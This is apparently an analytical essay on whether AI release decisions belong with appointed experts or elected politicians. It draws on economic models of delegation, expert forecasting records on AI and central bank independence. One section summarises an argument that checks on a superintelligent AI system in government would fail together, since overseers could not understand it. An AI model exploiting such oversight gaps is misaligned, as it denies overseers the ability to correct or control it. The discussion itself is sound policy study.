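Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People who expect this protection will build, and the government will then pay for it, unless a law forbids building. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

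In both cases the government makes the best choice available at each moment but ends up with a worse result than it could have had, because people act on what they expect it to do later. By the time it decides, they have already acted, so it treats their behaviour as fixed and ignores how their expectations of its decision shaped that behaviour.

Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. They assume that unemployment is u = u* + λ(e − x), where x is inflation, e is the inflation people expected, and u* is the unemployment rate when inflation matches expectations. They leave the government's aims general, but in a simple version it minimises u + ax²/2, where a measures how much it dislikes inflation. Taking e as given, it chooses x = λ/a. The public can do the same calculation, so it expects that much inflation, and unemployment stays at u*. If λ is 0.5 and a is 0.1, inflation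 is 5 per cent and unemployment is no lower than it would be if people expected zero inflation and got it.

As a remedy, they proposed rules that were simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker broke one, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after a two-year delay.

A promise to stop an AI model at a danger threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers on a common scale, that releasing a model brings a gain of 10 and a catastrophe does 200 of harm. Careless work produces a model with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, an expected harm of 8. Careful work reduces the chance to 1 per cent, an expected harm of 2, but costs the developer 3. The careful model is worth 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 to society and the careless one 10 − 8 = 2, so the government announces that it will block any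 model with more than a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The developer then finishes a careless model. Blocking it would now gain society nothing, while releasing it is worth 2, so a government that weighs the numbers correctly allows the release. The developer expected this, so it didn't spend the 3. If it had believed the threat, it would have done the careful work, and the government would not have had to block anything.

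An expert with perfect knowledge and the same values as the government would make the same exception, because 2 is more than 0. So expertise by itself does not solve time inconsistency. An expert body helps only if it follows a rule it can't easily change, or if its members' goals differ from the government's.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed the second of these remedies, appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the formula above, an official whose a is 0.25 would cut inflation from 5 to 2 per cent without raising average unemployment. But Rogoff also found that such an official does too little to steady employment when a large shock hits the economy. The ideal central banker is therefore much more averse to inflation than the public, but still gives some weight to employment.

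The AI example has the same property. An official who counts harm between 1.25 and five times over will block the careless model but release the careful one. Suppose she counts it three times over. Developers who expect to face her will work carefully. The equivalent of Rogoff's shock could be an epidemic in which a model with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe has a benefit of 30 because it would speed up a vaccine. Its expected harm is 20, so its true value is 30 − 20 = 10, but she triples the harm, values the model at 30 − 60 = −30 and blocks it.

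Rogoff's remedy works only if the government can't dismiss the official as soon as she becomes inconvenient. Under the Wharton professors' design, the president could remove the heads of the supervisory body, so a developer with friends in the White House might still expect an exception. A legislature can repeal the statute that protects the official, but it would have to do so in public, with a recorded vote, which is harder than quietly granting a waiver.

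Governments sometimes keep a promise without any such device because they want people to believe their next one. This works best when the same decision comes up often and the government expects to be in office for a long time. It would be a weak safeguard in the year before an election, or for a type of danger that has never arisen.

### Pandering politicians and biased experts

The politicians in these models want what is best for the public. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole drop that assumption and ask which decisions should go to officials who need to win elections.

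In Maskin and Tirole's model, whoever holds office must choose between two actions, and later make another such choice. Voters have an opinion about which action is right, and they are correct with probability p, at least one half. The official knows for certain. With probability m she wants what the voters would want if they knew the facts, and otherwise she wants the opposite. She likes holding office, and she also wants a legacy, which means being the one who takes the action she believes in. A "politician" faces an election between the two decisions. "Judge" is their term for any official whom voters can't remove, including appointed regulators.

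Each correct decision scores one point. If voters make both decisions by referendum, the average score is 2p. A judge averages 2m because she does what she wants both times. A politician who cares mostly about staying in office takes the popular action before the election, whatever she knows, and does what she wants afterward, so she averages p + m, which is always between the other two scores. With p at 0.6 and m at 0.7, the referendum scores 1.2, the politician 1.3 and the judge 1.4.

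The ranking changes if the politician cares more about her legacy than about her job. She then makes the same first decision as a judge would, but voters keep her only if she takes the popular action, because officials who take it are more likely to share their aims. With the same numbers, this raises the score to 1.44, slightly above the judge's.

How soon voters find out whether a decision was right matters far more. If they are likely enough to know before the election, even a politician with bad aims makes the right choice, because she would lose office otherwise. The score under elections then rises to 1 + m, or 1.7 in the example, well above the judge's. If a politician values keeping office twice as much as getting her way once, she makes the right choice when the chance that voters find out in time is above one half. If the chance is below a quarter, she may pander.

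This gives a fairly direct test for AI decisions. Voters would learn within days that a new chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It might take them years to learn that a model had helped someone grow a pathogen. If a regulator blocked the model, they might never learn whether that decision was right.

Maskin and Tirole also consider officials who must spend effort to discover the facts. A politician who plans to do what is popular needs only an opinion poll, so she has less reason to pay for a technical study. They conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed bureaucrats, though with less discretion than elected officials have. This supports giving appointed experts a veto over a short list of dangers more than it supports giving them general power over the AI industry.

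But they also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, since even an ambitious politician may put her legacy first when deciding, for example, whether to go to war. The decision to stop all frontier training would be both highly technical and extremely important, so their two conclusions conflict about who should make it.

The argument about legacy looks weak here. Voters remember who won a war, but they are unlikely to honor someone for preventing an accident they never saw. The other advantage of elections is that voters can dismiss a bad official before the next decision, which doesn't help much if the first decision was irreversible. Maskin and Tirole observe that this advantage shrinks as the first decision becomes more important relative to later ones, although they are comparing politicians with referendums. But nothing in the model corrects judges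 whose aims differ from the public's.

Maskin and Tirole's remarks about evaluation boards suggest that experts could evaluate officials instead of making decisions themselves. A body such as the US General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, reports to voters on how well officials have done. This increases the chance that voters find out in time, which is what made politicians behave well in the model. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the evaluators should be unelected, because elected ones might pander too, while the officials they evaluate should face elections. For AI, this would favour experts who publish test results over experts with a veto, provided that voters can use the results before the harm occurs.

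Real regulators often fall between the two types, as when a legislature appoints them and decides whether to reappoint them. Vlaicu (2009), in *Executive Performance under Direct and Hierarchical Accountability Structures*, models that arrangement and finds that it can improve an executive's performance more than direct election does, even though the legislators may serve voters badly. The advantage is clearer when the issues are complex and when voters monitor well. The arrangement may therefore not help much with an agency whose evidence is secret, since voters can't monitor it well.

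### Which tasks suit which official

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini disagree with the assumption that appointed officials answer to nobody. In their model, a bureaucrat wants others, including possible employers, to think she is talented, while a politician wants to be re-elected. The results each achieves depend on talent, effort and luck, but observers see only the results.

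The bureaucrat benefits from every improvement in her reputation, while the politician only has to do better than voters would expect from a replacement. Let V be the variance of talent among possible officials and N the variance of luck. If both prizes are worth 1, an extra unit of effort earns the bureaucrat V/(V + N) and the politician 1/√(2π(V + N)). With V and N both equal to 1, that is 0.5 for the bureaucrat and 0.28 for the politician. If V rises to 4, the bureaucrat gets 0.8 and the politician 0.18. The size of the gap depends on how much each values the prize, but a rise in V always increases the bureaucrat's incentive and reduces the politician's.

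In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a bureaucrat works harder when officials differ a lot in talent, because good results then reveal more about who is talented. A politician has less reason to work hard, because her effort is less likely to decide whether she passes the voters' threshold. This favours appointed officials for testing AI models, a new job at which some people are probably much better than others. When results depend more on luck, both have less reason to work hard, so the model gives no general reason to prefer the expert if nobody can tell whether a quiet year was due to good regulation.

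It also matters whom the expert wants to impress. Many of the employers that might hire someone who can test frontier models are frontier developers. Ambition makes a regulator better at her job if those developers hire the most accurate testers, but worse if they hire the most lenient ones.

In a companion paper covering more tasks, they find that bureaucrats also do better where policy is prone to time inconsistency or where powerful interests have a large stake in the outcome. Politicians do better where a policy needs to stay flexible, interacts with many others, or requires compensating the losers. On these criteria, as on Tucker's, a veto over models that help with biological weapons suits an appointed official, while a slowdown of the whole industry, which would also mean adjusting trade and defence policy, suits politicians.

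In taxation, where promises are also hard to keep, politicians' interests can lead them far from this ideal division. In 1999 the Business Council of Australia proposed that an independent agency set taxes within limits fixed by the legislature, but Alesina and Tabellini note that societies never seem to do this. They argue that voters who didn't yet know whether they would be rich or poor would often prefer a bureaucrat to distribute the money, if someone could instruct her to be fair. Politicians keep the task because it lets them reward supporters and build a winning coalition.

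### A release decision in numbers

A simple example shows how bad a politician has to be before a biased expert would do better. Suppose releasing a model brings a visible gain of 10 and may cause a harm of 200. In a risky case, the chance of harm is 10 per cent and the release is worth 10 − 20 = −10. In a safe case, the chance is 2 per cent and the release is worth 10 − 4 = +6.

A politician counts only the fifth of the harm that would appear before the election. She values release at 10 − 4 = 6 in the risky case and 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 in the safe one, so she allows it in both. An over-cautious expert who triples the harm values release at 10 − 60 = −50 in the risky case and 10 − 12 = −2 in the safe one, and blocks it in both.

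Let q be the share of risky cases. The politician's decisions are worth 6(1 − q) − 10q on average, while the expert's are worth zero because the expert releases nothing. The expert therefore does better only when q is above 0.375. An unbiased, well-informed expert blocks the risky cases and releases the safe ones, which is worth 6(1 − q) on average. This is better than either alternative whenever there are some cases of each kind.

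| Share of risky cases | Politician | Over-cautious expert | Unbiased, informed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | −3.6 | 0 | 2.4 |

Moderate biases do not lead to wrong decisions here. An expert who counts the harm at twice its true size still gets both cases right, and she blocks safe models only if she counts it at more than 2.5 times its true size. A politician also gets both right if she counts more than half of the harm. One could therefore improve politicians' decisions without delegating them, for instance by publishing test results that make voters aware of the danger before the election.

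The example assumes that the expert can tell risky models from safe ones. If q is 0.3 and an unbiased expert relies on a test that misclassifies 20 per cent of each kind, her decisions are worth 2.76 on average instead of 4.2, still well above the politician's 1.2. The advantage disappears if the test is wrong about 42 per cent of the time. The politician could also read the test results, and an expert who hoped for a job with the developer might be as biased towards release as the politician is.

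The example assumes that developers don't respond to the decision-maker, but in reality they would. The expert who blocks both models counts harm at three times its true size, and in the earlier example of the careless and careful models, developers who expected to face such an official had a reason to work carefully. If the maker of the safe model can reduce the chance of harm from 2 to 1 per cent by spending 3, it will do so, and the expert will approve the model. Society then gets 5, which is slightly less than the 6 an unbiased expert would have delivered at once, but more than it gets if the model is blocked. If the developer can't make the model safer, the expert still blocks it and society gets nothing.

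The example also puts all gains and harms on one scale, although the people who gain may not be the people who are hurt. It gives no value to voters having a say. It treats counting harm three times over as a mistake, but Dahl's argument about risk applies here too, since people who think a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its casualties might want an official who weighs it that way.

### Why politicians give power away

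Even if delegation would improve a decision, politicians have to agree to it. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) assume that politicians care only about re-election and the benefits of office. They find that such politicians do delegate, but generally not the tasks that society would want them to. The politicians hand over risky policies so that somebody else takes the blame. The paper's example is central banks, which governments can use as scapegoats when the economy does badly. The politicians keep policies that attract campaign contributions or help to build coalitions, such as trade policy.

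The political scientist Morris Fiorina had described a similar game in *Congress: Keystone of the Washington Establishment* (1977). Members of Congress take credit for passing a vaguely worded law and leave an agency to write the unpopular details. When constituents complain, the members denounce the bureaucracy, step in to help them and take credit again.

If AI follows this pattern, politicians will readily let experts certify that a model is safe, because the experts will take the blame if it isn't. They will be less willing to give up control over subsidies, government contracts and exemptions for particular companies. They may also give the expert body little money or power, since an agency can serve as a scapegoat even if it can't do its job.

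Politicians may also delegate because they fear losing office. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), political scientist Terry Moe argued that a party in power knows its opponents will one day control any agency it creates, so it protects the agency with detailed rules and independent officials, even though this weakens its own control. A government that wanted strict AI rules might therefore prefer an independent regulator, especially if it expected to lose the next election.

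Moe also argues that a party usually needs some votes from the other side, and that opponents who can't stop an agency will try to make it ineffective. The 1970 US law on workplace safety divided the work among an agency that writes and enforces rules, a research institute in a different department and an independent commission that hears appeals. A legislature could divide an AI regulator in the same way, with the testers in one body, the power to block releases in another and the final decision in a third. Each division might be justifiable on its own, but together they could make it impossible to stop a model within 30 days.

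In *Delegating Powers* (1999), a study of major American laws passed after the Second World War, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argue that legislators weigh the effort of gathering information and working out a policy themselves against the risk that an agency will do something they dislike. Congress delegated more on technically uncertain subjects and gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party.

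In the basic model, a legislature weighs an agency's knowledge against the difference between their aims. Suppose the legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the result and what it wants. If it decides without knowing the relevant facts, its average loss is σ², the variance caused by those facts. An agency knows the facts but aims at a result a distance d from the legislature's ideal, so the loss from delegating is d². The legislature therefore delegates if d is smaller than σ. If σ is 3, it would accept an agency whose d is 2, since its loss would be 4 instead of 9, but refuse one whose d is 4, since its loss would be 16.

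Legislators know very little about what the next frontier model will be able to do, so they have a strong reason to delegate. But d, the distance between what legislators and experts want, may also be large. Experts who worry about catastrophe might block models that legislators want for economic growth or for the armed forces, and experts from the industry might approve models that legislators fear. Dictators also worry that a capable adviser may be able to replace them.

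This is a serious problem for Rogoff's remedy, which needs an official whose aims differ from the government's. Such an official has a large d by design, so the politicians she would restrain most have the least reason to appoint her. The most likely exception is Moe's case, in which politicians who are already cautious want to bind less cautious successors. Another is when a recent disaster makes politicians see keeping the decision as more dangerous than giving it up.

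Even then, politicians would give up control of a valuable industry. Frontier developers can offer campaign contributions, investment in a legislator's district and an advantage over rival countries, the sort of benefits Alesina and Tabellini expect politicians to hold on to. Politicians would give up fewer of these benefits by granting experts a veto limited to a few catastrophic risks than by granting them a general power over training, so the veto is easier to obtain.

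### Overseeing what one cannot understand

All these arguments for delegation assume that someone can tell whether the official is doing her job. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines what happens when no one can. He argues that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the official, judge her performance and take the power back, and that to do these things they need an understanding roughly comparable to hers.

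Central banks normally face several checks. A bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians can eventually replace her. Legislators have economists on their staff and can see whether inflation is on target. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. For example, a governor who explains herself badly still has to testify and can still lose her post.

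Rost's main case is a superintelligent AI system with a limited role in government. He argues that the checks on it would fail together because they all depend on overseers who can understand the system. Publishing its reasoning would be useless if nobody could follow it, nobody could assess its answers to questions, and overseers wouldn't know when to shut it down. The checks looked independent only because overseers could understand what they were overseeing.

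He distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limitations. The program was opaque because its developer claimed trade-secret protection, but people could have understood how it worked if they had been allowed to see. Full disclosure wouldn't be enough for an incomprehensible system, because no human could follow its reasoning.

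Rost's argument doesn't show that delegating to human AI experts must fail, because they are not superintelligent and a legislature can hire other experts to check their work. But he says the same pattern can appear whenever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system. This could happen with an AI regulator in two ways. Legislators may not understand the regulator's tests, and the regulator may not understand the models. Asking the regulator more questions would fix the legislators' problem but not the regulator's.

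Some of the checks on a central bank would also be harder to apply to an AI regulator. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but no comparable statistic measures the catastrophes a regulator has prevented. Secret test results would add to the difficulty, for the reason Dahl gave. The regulator's power could also grow in two ways that Rost describes. Legislatures may give an institution new subjects because it handled the old ones well, and an institution may exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Rost is writing about AI systems, but both processes could also occur with human institutions.

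A legislature can still check some things without understanding the science. It can give the same model to two teams of testers who don't communicate and see whether they agree. It can also make the experts predict in writing what a model will do and how likely that is, then compare the predictions with what happens.

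## How well experts have judged AI so far

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the American psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at the same rate, and the expert gave each one a probability. Tetlock then checked whether events that an expert called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time, and whether the expert gave higher odds to things that happened than to things that didn't.

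The average expert did roughly as well as someone who always gives three possible futures equal odds, and worse than simple rules that extend recent trends. Specialists predicted events in their own field hardly any better than well-read outsiders did.

Later tournaments, though, identified "superforecasters", the most accurate few per cent of participants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So forecasting is a real skill, but experts in a subject don't necessarily have it.

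### Forecasts that AI overtook

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is now chief scientist, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other AI tests, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

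Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the 3rd percentile among the participants. But individual participants were no more accurate than simple forecasts that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such forecasts.

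Technology sometimes arrives later than experts expect. The same experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The institute has run a monthly survey since June 2025. Its 339 experts include much-cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier developers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). On most questions they expect faster progress than the public does. The median expert thought that AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10 per cent for the median member of the public. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress.

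AI has already exceeded some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But a reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

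Something similar happened with the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses to track progress. A model's 80 per cent horizon is the length of software task it completes successfully four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the experts' year-end forecast.

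Forecasters who follow AI closely have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior and mostly expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They were too optimistic about one programming test, predicting 88 per cent when the result was 80.9, and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test, predicting 62 per cent when the result was 82.

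If an expert body writes its tests in advance, underestimating the pace of AI progress is more dangerous than overestimating it. A regulator that expects a capability in 2030 may not have a test ready if it arrives in 2026.

### What disagreement does to a vote

Even if experts are right on average, a panel has only a few seats, and the experts who might fill them disagree widely. In September 2026 the research project AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, describes the survey. AI Impacts sent the questions to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, and about 10 per cent of the recipients answered.

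Respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. It isn't clear why two questions that sound so similar produced answers 56 years apart.

The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very high figures. Respondents also disagreed about which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing faster than now, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower.

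In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5 per cent and the median superforecaster at 2.4 per cent, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the expert figure at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

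Researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. They counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so their answer doesn't contradict that of the institute's median expert, who put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by then at 0.3 per cent. But a minister who heard from only one of these panels would get a very different idea of how urgent the problem is from a minister who heard from only the other.

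The range is even wider among well-known individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe collected from secondary sources, including less than 0.01 per cent from LeCun, 10 to 20 per cent from Hinton, 20 per cent from Bengio and 99.9 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46 per cent. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

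Suppose a law creates a panel of five and fills it by lot from AI Impacts' respondents. Each member votes to block if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is above some threshold. Real release decisions concern one model and a narrower danger, but the survey shows how much the rules can matter. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of its question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. If members vote without influencing each other, the panel blocks with these probabilities:

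| Voting rule | Members block at 10 per cent risk | Members block at 25 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five votes needed to block | 52% | 11% |
| Four of five votes needed to block | 20% | 2% |
| Four of five votes needed to release | 82% | 39% |

With the lower threshold, the same pool of experts with the same beliefs could block 20 or 82 per cent of the time, depending only on which side needs four votes. A president who appointed the members instead could guarantee either result without choosing anyone unqualified.

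Discussion may not bring the members closer to agreement. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 experts and forecasters because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find what would change their minds, but remained about 20 percentage points apart.

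Disagreement among forecasters is useful because some of their errors cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This is the sounder part of the diversity argument for democracy. A panel could therefore have each member write down a probability before any discussion, then publish the median and the range. This wouldn't correct an error that most members share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

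The panel would also need to define its questions carefully. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a critic noticed the error, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. A legislator could easily have read the original figure as the probability of rapid progress.

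### Which expertise a release decision needs

It takes different skills to build a model, measure its dangers, forecast how society will respond and weigh people's interests against each other. The people Epoch AI studied predicted most AI test scores well but predicted effects outside the laboratory poorly. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

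Even their error on the cybersecurity test came partly from misjudging how developers would behave. Many of them thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because such scores would invite scrutiny.

Building AI also does not seem to make people better at foreseeing its effects. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. If forecasting skill were the main qualification for a seat, AI systems would soon qualify. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and a July analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters.

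Applying the earlier rule against models that help untrained people make pathogens mainly takes skill in measurement, such as designing the trial, choosing realistic tasks and knowing how many volunteers are needed for a reliable result. Experience of building models also helps, because testers who don't know how to get the best out of a model will underestimate what it can do, and someone has to check whether users can remove its safeguards.

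Applying a wider rule, such as one against "significant risk" of catastrophe, would also require social forecasting. Two models that are equally good at finding security flaws may pose different dangers, depending on how many criminals get access to them and how quickly hospitals repair their software. Weighing those dangers against the benefits also requires knowledge of the people affected. A panel made up entirely of Turing Award winners would be strong in building models but might be weak in these other areas.

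### Who pays the experts

Many of the people who know most about frontier models earn their living from them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received support from large technology companies. A count of how many leading experts own shares in frontier developers would be more useful to anyone appointing a regulator, but nobody seems to have published one.

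Leaving frontier developers' staff out of a survey makes the sample more independent, but it also excludes people who have seen models that nobody outside their companies has tested. AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents these staff, because their employers now publish less at the venues where it found respondents.

Money could distort judgement in either direction. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims about AI are partly marketing. But the record of forecasts about the speed of AI progress doesn't support dismissing the companies. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders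 expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

That result counts against excluding insiders, but it doesn't show that they should decide on releases. Predicting fast progress attracts investors, so over those 18 months the leaders had a financial interest in making the prediction that turned out to be right. When a finished model fails a safety test, acknowledging the failure may cost the company billions, and a good record of predicting the speed of progress is weak evidence of how its staff would judge that test.

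Philanthropic funding can also create ties. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the institute's panel, and Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. But anyone can check the panel's forecasts later, which gives some protection against bias. A regulator could publish its staff's shareholdings and ban staff from joining a developer for some years after they leave. If those rules are too strict, however, few qualified people will be left to hire, a problem nuclear regulators also face.

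### Experts compared with politicians

None of this shows that politicians would judge AI better than experts. The forecasting studies compare experts with superforecasters, simple rules and the public, but not with elected officials. Experts clearly beat the educated public in the 2022 tournament. Legislators might do better than that public because they have staff and briefings, or worse because they have less time and a party line to defend.

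However, a politician can ask experts for advice before she decides, so the case for giving them binding power depends on whether they would decide better than she would with that advice. If she usually follows good advice, transferring the decision to them gains little. It gains more if she understands the advice but ignores it because an election is near, which is the problem the economic models describe.

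The forecasting record may also make experts look worse than they would be at testing. Most of these errors concerned what future models would do, while a release decision concerns a model that already exists and can be tested. The median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard proved wrong within weeks, but anyone with access to GPT-5.2 could count the five problems it solved. Likewise, the 421 forecasters gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much models could help people with little training. A trial with such people would be better evidence of that than either a forecast or the developer's own rating.

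Testers can count how many volunteers complete a laboratory step, but they still have to predict how many people will try it after release. Luck could also decide whether a model passes, since one lucky answer on a 15-problem test raises the score by almost 7 percentage points.

No study has yet tested whether expert panels make better release decisions than elected officials. Researchers could give both groups the same evidence about past models, with the models' names removed, and ask each group whether to release, restrict or block them. Scoring the answers would be hard, because nobody can observe the harm that a blocked model would have done, and catastrophes are too rare to count. But researchers could ask both groups for predictions that can be checked, such as how many cases of misuse a developer will report within six months of a model's release and how many weeks users will take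 to defeat the model's safeguards.

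## What independent agencies in other fields show

Nobody has compared experts with politicians on AI release decisions, but governments have let appointed experts make other decisions for decades. Economists can compare countries where ministers control the central bank with countries where they don't. After a nuclear accident or a bank failure, investigators can read the regulator's files.

These comparisons are limited because governments choose whether to delegate, and those that do differ from the rest in many other ways. West Germany made its central bank independent in 1957, after two ruinous inflations within living memory, and its voters might have punished an inflationary government even without an independent bank. Official inquiries are selective too, since parliaments investigate reactor meltdowns but rarely study the reactors that a strict inspector kept safe. The evidence is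 therefore better for understanding how expert bodies succeed and fail than for estimating how a country would have done without one.

### Scoring independence

Central banks are the most cited model and the one economists have studied most. To compare them, researchers score each bank's independence by giving points for the protections in its statute. In a 1991 index, Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini gave one point if the governor's term was longer than five years, another if no government representative had to sit on the board, another if the government had no automatic right to borrow from the bank, and so on, up to 16 points.

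The most detailed index now uses 42 criteria to score central bank independence from 0 to 1. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, applies it to 155 countries and counts 370 legal reforms between 1923 and 2023, of which 279 increased independence. Scores depend partly on which criteria researchers choose, and the 1991 index and its main rival from 1992 share only nine. All three indexes also measure the wording of the law, so a central bank can score high even if its governor does whatever the president tells her.

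### What happened to inflation

The classic study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), compared average inflation in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 per cent a year. Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were among the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Inflation was also more stable under independent banks, while growth and unemployment were much the same either way.

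This was a simple correlation from a small sample of sixteen countries. The data also mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, which the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists among the criticisms of the early studies. A country that fixes its exchange rate has much less control over its own inflation, however independent its central bank is by law.

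The economist Adam Posen raised a more serious objection in the mid-1990s, summarised in the Bundesbank's 2026 speech *Central bank independence*. People in financial markets generally dislike inflation. Where they are influential, a country may get both an independent central bank and low inflation, even if independence does not cause the low inflation.

Later researchers studied more countries and used better methods. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting national traits, such as a memory of hyperinflation, can't explain the results. They also controlled for exchange-rate policy, capital controls, trade, income, political instability and inflation in the rest of the world.

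For a full democracy with a floating currency, the model predicts 14.8 per cent inflation if the central bank scores 0.2 for independence and 7.5 per cent if it scores 0.8. In an autocracy, the same change lowers predicted inflation only from 12.6 to 11.5 per cent. Predicted inflation is therefore higher in the democracy than in the autocracy when the central bank has little independence. This fits the theory that elections tempt governments to stimulate the economy, although the model can't show that elections are the reason.

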